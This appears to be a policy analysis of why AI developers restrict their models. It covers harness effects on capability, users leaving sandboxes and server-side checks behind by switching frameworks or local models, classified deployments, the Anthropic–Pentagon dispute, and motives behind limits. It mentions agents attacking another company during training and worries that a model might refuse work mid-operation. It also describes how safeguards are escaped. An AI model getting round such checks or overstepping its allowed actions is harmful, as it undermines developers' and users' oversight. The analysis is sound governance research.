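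OpenAI said that the agreement brought stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs, and credited technical progress by both companies. It didn't describe the protections, so they may stop SpaceX from training on OpenAI's outputs, as OpenAI had asked in August, or they may be another promise from SpaceX, the kind of assurance OpenAI had said it couldn't trust. Commercial motives may explain the reversal just as well as the protections do.

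### What a scaffold does to a model's ability

The choice of scaffold, or harness, also affects how capable a model is. On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, published two scores for the same model, GPT-6 Astra. It scored 62.7% in the foundation's Standard harness, which is neutral between developers, and 99.9% in a harness that used OpenAI's context management, the software that selects which information stays available to the model as a session gets longer.

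The comparison is better evidence of a scaffold's effect than OpenAI's earlier figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, because ARC Prize doesn't sell the model. *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In* reports that Sol also needed only a sixth as many output tokens when it kept its reasoning between turns and condensed long sessions. Under a rate limit that counts tokens, it could therefore have done more work as well as better work.

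A third-party agent can also use these features, which OpenAI offers through its API, but its makers may have to rebuild much of their software first. The same post, from a company that sells a rival approach, argues that developers train their models to work best in their own harnesses. If so, a user who switches to an outside framework often gets an agent that is less capable as well as less restricted.

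This matters for any limit that depends on a test score. Suppose a developer will restrict a model if it completes 80% of a set of attack tasks, and the choice of harness matters as much for those tasks as it did for Astra's puzzles. The model scores 63% in a plain harness, so the developer releases it. A customer with a better harness can then get a score well above 80% from the same model. The effect may be smaller for hacking than for puzzles, but it isn't zero, since the gap between two OpenAI models on ExploitBench narrowed when OpenAI gave them twice as many turns.

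A developer's own harness is a sensible place to test for dangerous abilities if it usually gets the most out of the model, but it's a poor place to test for accidents. A model may rarely delete the wrong files in Codex partly because of the sandbox and the reviewer, and an outside harness may have neither. Developers should therefore test for dangerous abilities in the harness that gets the most out of the model, and for accidents in the one with the fewest safeguards that customers commonly use.

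Developers can't test every framework, and somebody may build a better one after release. The developer of a hosted model can then repeat the tests and tighten its server-side checks. If the weights are downloadable, the developer needs to leave a margin below the threshold from the start, because it can't tighten anything later.

### Changing the agent and the model together

OpenCode works with many models, so a user who has switched to it from Claude Code can change models in the settings. If the user runs GLM-5.3 Flash on their own computer, no requests go to Anthropic or any other developer. Anthropic's server-side limits, prompts and sandbox then no longer apply. The only remaining limits are the new model's own refusals and any protections the user sets up.

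File permissions and websites' own blocks still apply, since no AI developer controls them. An employer can also require a sandbox on its own machines, whichever model its staff use.

The user loses some capability, because open models are several months behind and the new model can't read the old one's encrypted reasoning. A good scaffold may restore part of it, but it might not close the gap in hacking.

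### Counting what escapes

Some agent sessions outside first-party products still have a sandbox or a reviewer, so the share of use without these limits is smaller than the share outside those products. Suppose 30% of a model's agent sessions run in outside frameworks, and two-thirds of those have a working sandbox or a reviewer. The outside sessions with neither would make up 10% of all sessions. Some first-party sessions would add to that figure, since people also turn off the sandbox and prompts in first-party products.

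OpenAI and Anthropic could supply the first number for their hosted models. They know which requests come from their own agents, and the rejected logins of early 2026 show that Anthropic can recognise at least some outside tools. But they can't tell from a request whether the user's computer has a sandbox. To find that out, the makers of OpenClaw, OpenCode and browser-use would have to ask volunteers to share their settings, and researchers would have to check whether those volunteers are more careful than other users.

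Locally run models are harder to count because they send nothing to a developer. Download figures don't help much, since one person may download a model five times and never use it, while another copies it to a hundred machines. Surveying a random sample of programmers, and inspecting some of their settings with permission, would give a better estimate. Anyone who collects accident reports should also record the model, the framework and which protections were on. With both sets of data, researchers could compare accidents per thousand sessions in Claude Code with the rate for the same Claude model in OpenCode.

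## Models on classified and air-gapped networks

Some governments run closed models on networks where the developer can't see their queries. The public still can't download the weights, but the customer must run the checks that normally run on the developer's servers, or no one does. The developer can still limit use by contract. Anthropic and the Pentagon have been in court since March 2026 after a dispute over a contract that restricted how the US military could use Claude.

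### Running a closed model without the internet

An air-gapped network has no connection to the public internet. The strictest have no outside connection at all, and staff carry in new files on disks they have checked. A classified cloud is usually less isolated. It serves many government sites over secret networks and may exchange files with less secret networks through guarded gateways. Provider staff with security clearances can maintain it, so a developer may still be able to run and update software there.

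The steps below show how Claude reaches a Pentagon system. They come mostly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which relies on evidence from Anthropic that the government didn't rebut.

1. Anthropic gives the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, which installs the weights on approved hardware.
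2. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test the model on prompts that imitate real work. Anthropic answers their feedback but doesn't supervise the tests.
3. The customer connects the model to tools inside the network. The model can search documents stored there, but not the web.
4. Prompts and logs stay on the network, where Anthropic can't read them.
5. For an update, Anthropic trains a new model, and the customer tests it before it replaces the old one.

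In May 2024 Microsoft announced that US intelligence agencies could use GPT-4 on a cloud with no connection to the internet. The model could read the agencies' files but didn't learn from them, so one user's secrets couldn't turn up in another user's answers. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers, in March 2025. Later that year Google began offering Gemini on hardware that customers install in their own buildings, including a version that needs no connection to Google.

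Governments isolate these systems to protect their secrets rather than to contain the models. GPT-4 and Gemini were already on sale to the public, with web access, when Microsoft and Google offered the isolated versions. Claude Gov's rules permitted offensive hacking, which Anthropic would be unlikely to permit if it had isolated the model out of fear of what it could do. Isolation also prevents an agent that goes wrong on a secret network from attacking public websites, but the agent may be able to reach military files that matter far more. OpenAI, by contrast, took its training environments offline to contain the models.

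### What passes to the customer

The table compares ordinary Claude with Claude Gov and the classified service described in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The last column is OpenAI's own account.

| Limit | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov at the Pentagon | OpenAI's classified service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Apply | Apply, with training suited to government work | Apply; OpenAI won't supply models without safety training |
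| Live checks | Detect harmful use and sometimes block it | Record risk scores that Anthropic can't see; can't block anything | OpenAI runs and updates its own classifiers |
| Developer's view of prompts | Possible, within its data rules | None | Unconfirmed; cleared OpenAI staff are "in the loop" |
| Usage rules | Standard policy | Looser policy, enforceable only as a contract | Contract |
| Switching the model off | Anthropic can | Anthropic can't | OpenAI can end the contract; how fast it could cut access is unconfirmed |

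With Claude Gov, Anthropic lost much of what it would have lost by publishing the weights, but it still had a known customer that had accepted its terms and would probably want the next model.

OpenAI criticised other developers for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work. The court record partly supports this criticism, because Claude Gov's monitoring couldn't stop any use of the model, though the model's training still could.

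### The Pentagon's suppliers

In July 2025 the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. They show that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", and these prototypes became the basis of the tools on the Pentagon's classified networks. The government redacted much of the text, and OpenAI's is the only released contract that covers a classified deployment.

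The list of suppliers below is from early September 2026. It is based on RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT і Grok заходять у Пентагон*, which cites a Pentagon press release, and Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). Any changes since then are unconfirmed.

| Supplier | Known arrangement |
|---|---|
| Google | Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal for its staff |
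| OpenAI | ChatGPT Mil on the portal for unclassified work since 31 August; a separate agreement for classified use |
| xAI | Grok on the portal since 31 August, for supply work and military operations |
| Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, Reflection AI | Named as partners; details unconfirmed |
| Anthropic | Excluded; the Pentagon set 30 September as the deadline for ending its use |

More than 1.7 million of the Pentagon's three million staff had used the portal by then. The list includes model developers, cloud companies and chip companies, but doesn't show which of them supply classified networks.

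### Two clauses that Anthropic would not drop

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to replace its usage rules with permission for "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person making the decision.

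Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would permit too much. It also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It didn't consider Claude reliable enough for use in weapons, where a mistake could kill people. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

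The Pentagon held that the military, not a software company, decides how to fight. Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that other suppliers would never hold a veto over him. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. Thayer argues that a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses. This objection is strong against exceptions by telephone, since an officer in the middle of an operation can't wait for an answer, but weaker against a fixed ban, which officers can plan around.

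On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions, or label the company a supply-chain risk, which would let him exclude it from sensitive military systems. The judge later pointed out that these threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is essential and the second that it is dangerous.

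Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, including non-military work. He made the designation formal on 3 March under two laws.

### Opposite rulings on two laws

Anthropic sued in California over the first law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" sabotages a military system. The court suspended the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It reasoned that the law concerns secret sabotage, and that openly insisting on contract terms isn't sabotage. It also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had meanwhile stopped claiming that Anthropic could shut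 Claude off during an operation, and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers risks from "any person". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that law, 2–1. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority held that the law doesn't require hostile intent. The majority also concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public statements, had prompted the designation. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

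The majority accepted the Pentagon's fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, causing deaths. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the judges thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. They also relied on earlier refusals at a government agency, probably those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. That episode is weak evidence of how Claude Gov would behave in a war, because the agency was using the commercial model rather than Claude Gov and Anthropic fixed the problem.

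The general worry is more reasonable, because a model keeps its trained refusals on an isolated network and testing can't cover every request. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one of the majority judges called the model "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. But the same is true of the models that OpenAI, Google and xAI supply, so it doesn't explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic. The government's conduct also counts against the idea that Anthropic was a serious threat. After the designation, officials talked with the company about using Mythos, and in June Trump said that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, according to RUSI.

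On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that American companies otherwise risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Whether the court has made a decision since then is unconfirmed.

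The second designation stays in force until a court or the government changes it (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). The Pentagon expected to finish moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified use on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had rejected, but said it had secured three red lines: no domestic mass surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions about people.

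The published contract is narrower than these red lines. It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and the Pentagon writes its own policy. OpenAI replies that today's rules will still apply under the contract even if the government later changes them. The published text only partly supports this claim. It gives a date for the directive on testing autonomous weapons, but not for the policies that determine when a person must be in control.

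The surveillance clause was strengthened on 2 March and now rules out deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. Anthropic's argument that the law is outdated suggests that such data is a real gap. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement. But the clause doesn't address Anthropic's fear that the model might collect too much by accident.

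OpenAI relies on more than the contract. It supplies the model only through a cloud, not on devices such as drones, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. This makes such a weapon harder to build, but a model in a data centre could still pick targets and send them to a weapon with a working radio link. OpenAI also says that its classifiers let it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. A classifier might flag a request to guide a missile. It would have more trouble with a request to match names across two databases, which can look the same whether the people are foreign suspects or American protesters. Amodei reportedly dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater" in a memo published by a news site, though he is a competitor and the memo dates from the day Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business.

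A disputed document also raises doubts about the model's refusals. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document, released by the Pentagon, with a clause asking for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the clause. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. A separate document, signed by both parties on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted some version of the contract three weeks before the classified agreement. OpenAI may well be right about the final text, but outsiders can't check because the Pentagon hasn't released a version that both sides accept as final.

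### Enforcing a contract without seeing the use

To enforce a contract, a developer has to learn of a breach, prove it and have a remedy. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, so it would have depended on a journalist, a contractor or an official to report a breach. The evidence would probably have been secret. If Anthropic had ended the contract, the installed copy would have kept working, and the company could only have refused to supply the next one.

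A supplier could also lose the Pentagon's trust by asking how its model was used. An Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon software contractor about Claude's use in one operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, but Michael still cited the question as a reason for distrust, and other suppliers have now seen this happen.

The terms still have some force. Military lawyers read contracts, and an official who ignores one risks an internal investigation or a hearing in Congress. The Pentagon fought hard to remove two clauses, which suggests it did not feel free to ignore them, though it may also have fought on principle, to avoid giving any supplier a veto. Contract limits probably restrain officials who want to follow the rules but do little to stop a deliberate, secret breach. Licences on open-weight models have much the same weakness.

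OpenAI's published terms don't mention a right to inspect the Pentagon's logs. A useful audit would need several rights that a contract could grant:

- The Pentagon keeps complete logs, including the model version and the tools connected to it, in a form that the unit under audit can't edit.
- An auditor with a security clearance reads them. The auditor answers to neither the developer nor that unit, and could work for the department's inspector general with outside technical experts.
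- The auditor may tell the developer and Congress whether a breach occurred, even if the details stay secret.
- The contract sets the consequence in advance, such as an order to the cloud provider to suspend the unit's access.

The weapons rule would be easier to audit than the surveillance rule. An auditor could inspect which systems receive the model's output and look for a link to a weapon that fires without human approval. Requests that break the surveillance rule can be mixed in with millions of ordinary ones. If one session in 10,000 broke the rule, a random sample of 3,000 sessions would have only about a 26% chance of including one. The auditor would do better to start with sessions that touched databases about Americans or that the monitoring software scored as high risk. Claude Gov already recorded such scores, though Anthropic couldn't read them.

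Auditors could measure how many forbidden requests they miss by having a trusted official plant some, involving invented people, without telling them when. If the auditors found 45 of 50 planted requests, a clean report would be decent evidence that the unit was keeping to the contract, provided all its requests went through the logged system.

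## Safety, computing cost, liability or strategy

Anthropic kept two clauses in its dispute with the Pentagon even though it lost the business over them, so it probably meant what it said about the dangers. Most limits are harder to explain. A cap on messages might slow down criminals, save computing power, or do both. One way to investigate a developer's motive is to work out what the developer would do under each possible motive, then compare that with what it did.

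### What each motive predicts

| Motive | The limit should tighten when | The limit should relax when |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A test or accident reveals more danger, even if sales suffer | Better safeguards arrive, or the danger proves smaller |
| Computing cost | Demand exceeds capacity | The developer gets more capacity |
| Liability | A law, contract, lawsuit or insurer leaves the developer to pay for harm | Somebody else takes on the risk |
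| Strategy | A customer or competitor threatens the business | The rival stops competing or accepts terms |

These predictions often agree, so the useful cases are those in which they differ.

### Computing shortages and usage caps

Usage caps fit the computing-cost prediction well. PYMNTS's *AI Usage Limits Are Becoming the New Reality for Consumers* reports that in March 2026 Anthropic temporarily doubled Claude's usage limits, but only outside peak hours. Data centres have more spare processors at those times, while criminal misuse can do as much harm at any hour.

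Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reports that by May, Anthropic was struggling to meet demand from programmers, which had led to "aggressive rate caps". Anthropic then agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* credits this and other computing deals for three changes that took effect the same day. The company doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits for paying customers, stopped lowering them at peak hours for Pro and Max subscribers, and raised the API caps for its Opus models.

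The increase was largest for the smallest API customers. Shrivastava reports in *Anthropic hikes Claude usage limits for paid users post SpaceX compute deal* that their cap rose from 30,000 input tokens a minute to 500,000, almost 17 times as many. Anthropic's announcement mentioned no new safeguard that would have made the higher cap safer. If the old cap was meant to prevent misuse, the company would have needed some reason to think the danger had fallen.

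The caps didn't follow capacity exactly. Anthropic raised them at once but expected to receive the new capacity over the following month, so it may also have wanted to placate customers. It left out the free plan, which suggests that revenue influenced who benefited. In September it permanently raised Claude Code's weekly limits by another 25% on paid plans, according to Saini's *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans* (2026).

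Anthropic has a financial reason to raise caps as its capacity grows. It has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to renting chips and servers, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that many of the company's infrastructure costs are fixed, while its revenue depends mostly on how much customers use. Anthropic therefore pays for processors even when they sit idle and earn nothing.

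Cost less fully explains Anthropic's ban on subscription logins in third-party apps. The ban was still in force in November, six months after the SpaceX deal. It also keeps subscribers in Anthropic's own products, so Anthropic may have left it in place for strategic reasons.

### Sales given up or delayed

A safety limit should apply even when it costs revenue, and delaying a new model can cost a lot. Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter. If OpenAI's sales follow a similar pattern, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was expensive, although OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

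Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms also risked losing it business beyond that contract. On 26 October, the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned public share sale. In it, Anthropic warned that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or abandon purchases, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

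However, giving up sales doesn't prove that a company cares about other people. Anthropic also told investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and its results, NDTV Profit reports. A company that cared only about long-term profit might therefore hold back a model that seemed likely to attack outsiders. A costly delay shows that the company expected a release to be worse, but not whether it was more worried about the victims or itself.

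### Selling access to a restricted model

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* argues that trusted access gives both companies "the best of both worlds", because they can keep hacking abilities from attackers while still making money from those abilities. By June, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Control over access is valuable to the developer, whatever its reason for restricting the model.

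Safety and limited computing power could each explain why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. The company attributed the restrictions to a lack of strong safeguards, but it was also short of computing power and might have struggled to serve a popular new model anyway. By the time it released Fable 5 to the public in June, it had both built the safeguards and gained the SpaceX capacity, so either explanation also fits the timing of the wider release.

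Anthropic redirected some risky questions about security and biology from Fable 5 to the weaker Opus 4.8, and accepted at launch that this would affect some legitimate work. A limit meant to save computing power would have redirected long requests on any subject. Anthropic also continued to restrict access to Mythos 5, which lacked Fable's safeguards, after the company had more computing capacity. Safety therefore seems to explain which abilities Anthropic withheld, while revenue may explain why it still sold them to selected customers.

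Both companies have subsidised access for defenders, which is some evidence that they aren't simply trying to charge as much as possible, though a subsidy can also win customers who pay later. OpenAI gives individual Daybreak members reduced refusals only in Codex, its own agent, which more strongly suggests a commercial motive.

### GPT-4 and the reasons companies give

Developers sometimes admit to mixed motives. In March 2023 OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training data and training method. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* attributed this to "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models, without saying which mattered more. OpenAI also planned to share further details with outsiders who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

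GPT-4 is now far behind many downloadable models, so publishing its weights or training details would probably add little danger. It wouldn't help competitors much either, unless it revealed methods that OpenAI still uses. Yet OpenAI doesn't appear to have published them. Liability may be part of the reason, because a list of the training data could help authors suing over copyright. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI has had a good reason to spend time on it, either.

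A company's stated reasons are weak evidence of its real ones because it chooses them for an audience. In a prospectus, a company has a legal reason to disclose risks, since shareholders may sue if it hides one, but it also wants people to buy its shares. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but notes that long lists of risks are common in such filings. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal company. Legal concerns might therefore have pushed Anthropic to emphasize risks in the filing, while the wish to attract investors might have pushed it to play them down.

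Formal safety policies don't predict what companies will do much better. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Many policies said that a company "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, which leaves it free to pause or continue. The study graded what companies had promised, so a company may behave better or worse than its score suggests.

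### Lawsuits, insurers and legal duties

Liability should affect limits most when a developer can't insure against the cost of harm. By October 2025, OpenAI had reportedly bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one person told the Financial Times that the figure was much lower, according to Insurance Journal (2025). All the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of what the company might owe. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) describes copyright suits that could cost OpenAI billions and a suit by the family of a teenager who died by suicide. Insurers hesitate to cover such losses partly because they lack reliable data on past incidents, according to Econofact.

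Anthropic has the same problem. It warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It may also be unable to insure some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*.

Businesses that use AI may also lose insurance cover. Insurance Journal (2026) describes three standard clauses that let insurers exclude injury, property damage or certain other harms caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer Berkley introduced a much broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. In July nobody knew how many insurers would adopt the standard clauses. Some existing policies may cover AI accidents because they don't mention them.

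Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026, so users approved fewer actions themselves. If insurers' caution were driving the limits on agents, developers would likely have added confirmations that year instead. Lawsuits may not have put much pressure on developers to limit agents yet. Insurance Journal reports that most AI litigation concerned issues such as copyright, privacy and discrimination, which gives developers more reason to keep training data secret than to have agents ask before deleting a file. Liability better explains the terms that make users responsible for purchases by Claude in Chrome.

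The main AI laws mostly require developers to write safety policies and follow them. Developers covered by the European Union's AI Act can show that they comply by signing a code of practice and giving their safety policy to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a policy that also covers internal use. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own policy, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, had not taken effect by December 2026, so it can explain only what developers did to prepare for it.

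A $1 million fine is small for these companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, which is about $1 million every 16 minutes. Fining a company for breaking its own promises may also encourage it to promise less. The laws still give regulators documents to examine, but they don't generally require a developer to keep its weights closed or ask permission before an agent acts.

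Some regional exclusions look like responses to law. Meta's Llama 4 policy denies people and companies based in the European Union rights to the models that handle images, but lets them use products built on those models. The models are equally capable inside and outside the EU, so danger doesn't explain the difference. By contrast, Anthropic gives up sales by excluding companies mostly owned by Chinese entities, even outside China, so national security and competition with Chinese developers could both explain that exclusion.

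### Limits that fall on rivals

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use a model's outputs to build competing models. A rule meant for safety would apply to anyone whose copy might lack the original's safeguards, including hobbyists who don't plan to sell anything. The focus on competitors is therefore strong evidence of a strategic motive. Axios reports that the US Trade Representative called Chinese distillation a form of intellectual property theft, which also treats it mainly as a commercial wrong. But distillation can spread dangerous abilities along with useful ones, so a ban adopted for commercial reasons might also make people safer.

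The Cursor dispute also fits the strategic prediction. OpenAI announced the cutoff after SpaceX, which owns a competitor, bought the editor, and canceled the cutoff once SpaceX accepted new terms. If those terms prevent distillation, they may also have resolved a safety concern.

Closed developers benefit when governments examine open models more closely, which is partly why they are accused of regulatory capture. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that it was "very suspicious timing" for American companies to ask for a slowdown while cheaper Chinese models were taking their customers. But she also believes the companies are worried about safety.

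Anthropic's support for a Massachusetts bill is harder to explain as an attack on rivals. Axios reports that the version Anthropic endorsed would have required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements. The stricter version would also have applied to Anthropic, although a rich company that already tests its models could comply more easily than a small one.

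### The tests applied

The table gives the strongest fact for and against each plausible reading. Some limits appear twice because two readings have good support.

| Limit | Reading | Strongest fact for | Strongest fact against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed weights | Safety | OpenAI tested gpt-oss for biological risks before publishing it | OpenAI still hasn't published GPT-4's weights |
| Closed weights | Strategy | Anthropic gets nearly all its revenue from its AI tools | OpenAI gave away gpt-oss, which can replace some paid use |
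| Licence conditions | Strategy | Llama's separate licence is only for very large companies | Its forbidden uses apply to everyone |
| Trusted access | Safety | Anthropic's approved security users still can't bypass its biology safeguards | OpenAI kept individuals' reduced refusals in its own agent only |
| Trusted access | Strategy | Organisations lobbied for access that only the developer could give | Both companies subsidised defenders |
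| Staged rollout | Safety | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests | GPT-6 Astra's restricted stage lasted a day |
| Staged rollout | Computing cost | More expensive ChatGPT plans got GPT-6 Astra first | All paying users got GPT-6.2 Astra on the same day |
| Rate limits | Computing cost | Anthropic raised caps when it announced new capacity | Free users got no increase |
| Subscription-login ban | Computing cost | Flat-rate agents strained Anthropic's capacity | The ban outlasted the increase in capacity |
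| Customer sandboxes | Safety | Codex keeps local network access off, though this is inconvenient | Users can turn the whole sandbox off |
| Offline training | Safety | OpenAI accepted delays to its research | It acted after its agents had attacked another company, so liability fits too |
| Permission prompts | Safety | Anthropic relaxed them after building a classifier | Fewer prompts also make Claude Code easier to sell |
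| Browser blocklists and task bans | Liability | Anthropic blocks pirated content | It opened banking sites to the agent, which exposes it to costly mistakes |
| Bans on training rivals | Strategy | The terms single out competing models | Copies may lack the original's safeguards |
| Regional exclusions | Liability | Meta withholds some rights only in the EU | No general law explains Anthropic's rule on Chinese ownership |
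| Bans on military uses | Safety | Anthropic gave up the Pentagon's business | A principled refusal can attract customers and staff |

The finding on rate limits is the firmest because the caps changed with the time of day and available capacity, while the model's danger stayed much the same. The reason for closed weights is difficult to determine because withholding a new flagship model's weights usually serves both safety and strategy. The reason for relaxing permission prompts is also uncertain, since Anthropic had a better safeguard by then but also a more convenient product to advertise.

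A company can adopt a limit for one reason and keep it for another. Anthropic might have first restricted Mythos out of caution, then kept the restriction because it found that customers valued exclusive access. If so, its original explanation would have been honest when it was given but would now be out of date.

### Motive and effectiveness

A limit can work even if the developer adopted it for a selfish reason. For example, a cap that Anthropic sets to save computing power also forces a distiller to use more accounts. Permission prompts seem to have been a sincere attempt to prevent accidents, but the testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands.

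A developer's motive for limiting a model helps predict whether the limit will last. A cap imposed because processors are scarce can't be relied on to prevent misuse after the shortage ends. A limit imposed for fear of lawsuits may disappear if the developer finds an insurer or persuades customers to accept the risk.

### Records and experiments that would separate the motives

The most useful records would date from before a company announced its decision, when it had less reason to make its explanation look good. For a delayed release, investigators would want the test results that staff saw, the revenue staff expected the company to lose, and any conditions they set for going ahead. For a usage cap, investigators would need hourly data on spare capacity and records of the options managers rejected. Lawsuits, including California's case against OpenAI, could make some of these records public,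 although lawyers' advice to the company would probably stay confidential.

Anthropic expected SpaceX to deliver all the agreed computing capacity in December 2026, at a cost of about $3.1 billion a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If computing cost explains the caps, they should rise soon afterwards, unless demand grows just as fast. Comparing the caps with the share of capacity in use could provide another test. If processors stood idle while the caps stayed the same, price or safety would be a better explanation.

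Testing retired models could help show why developers keep weights closed. A developer could have outsiders test whether a retired flagship is more dangerous than current open models. If it isn't, safety is no longer a good reason to withhold its weights. The developer might have another reason, such as copyright or methods it wants to protect, and could say which.

Researchers could test for strategy by comparing how quickly a developer approves two security firms that pose similar risks and have similar staff and controls, one of which belongs to a competitor. Testing for liability requires comparing limits across legal jurisdictions or before and after insurance renewals. If a developer adds confirmation steps for business customers whose insurers have just excluded AI, but not for otherwise identical customers who are still covered, it is probably responding to the insurance.
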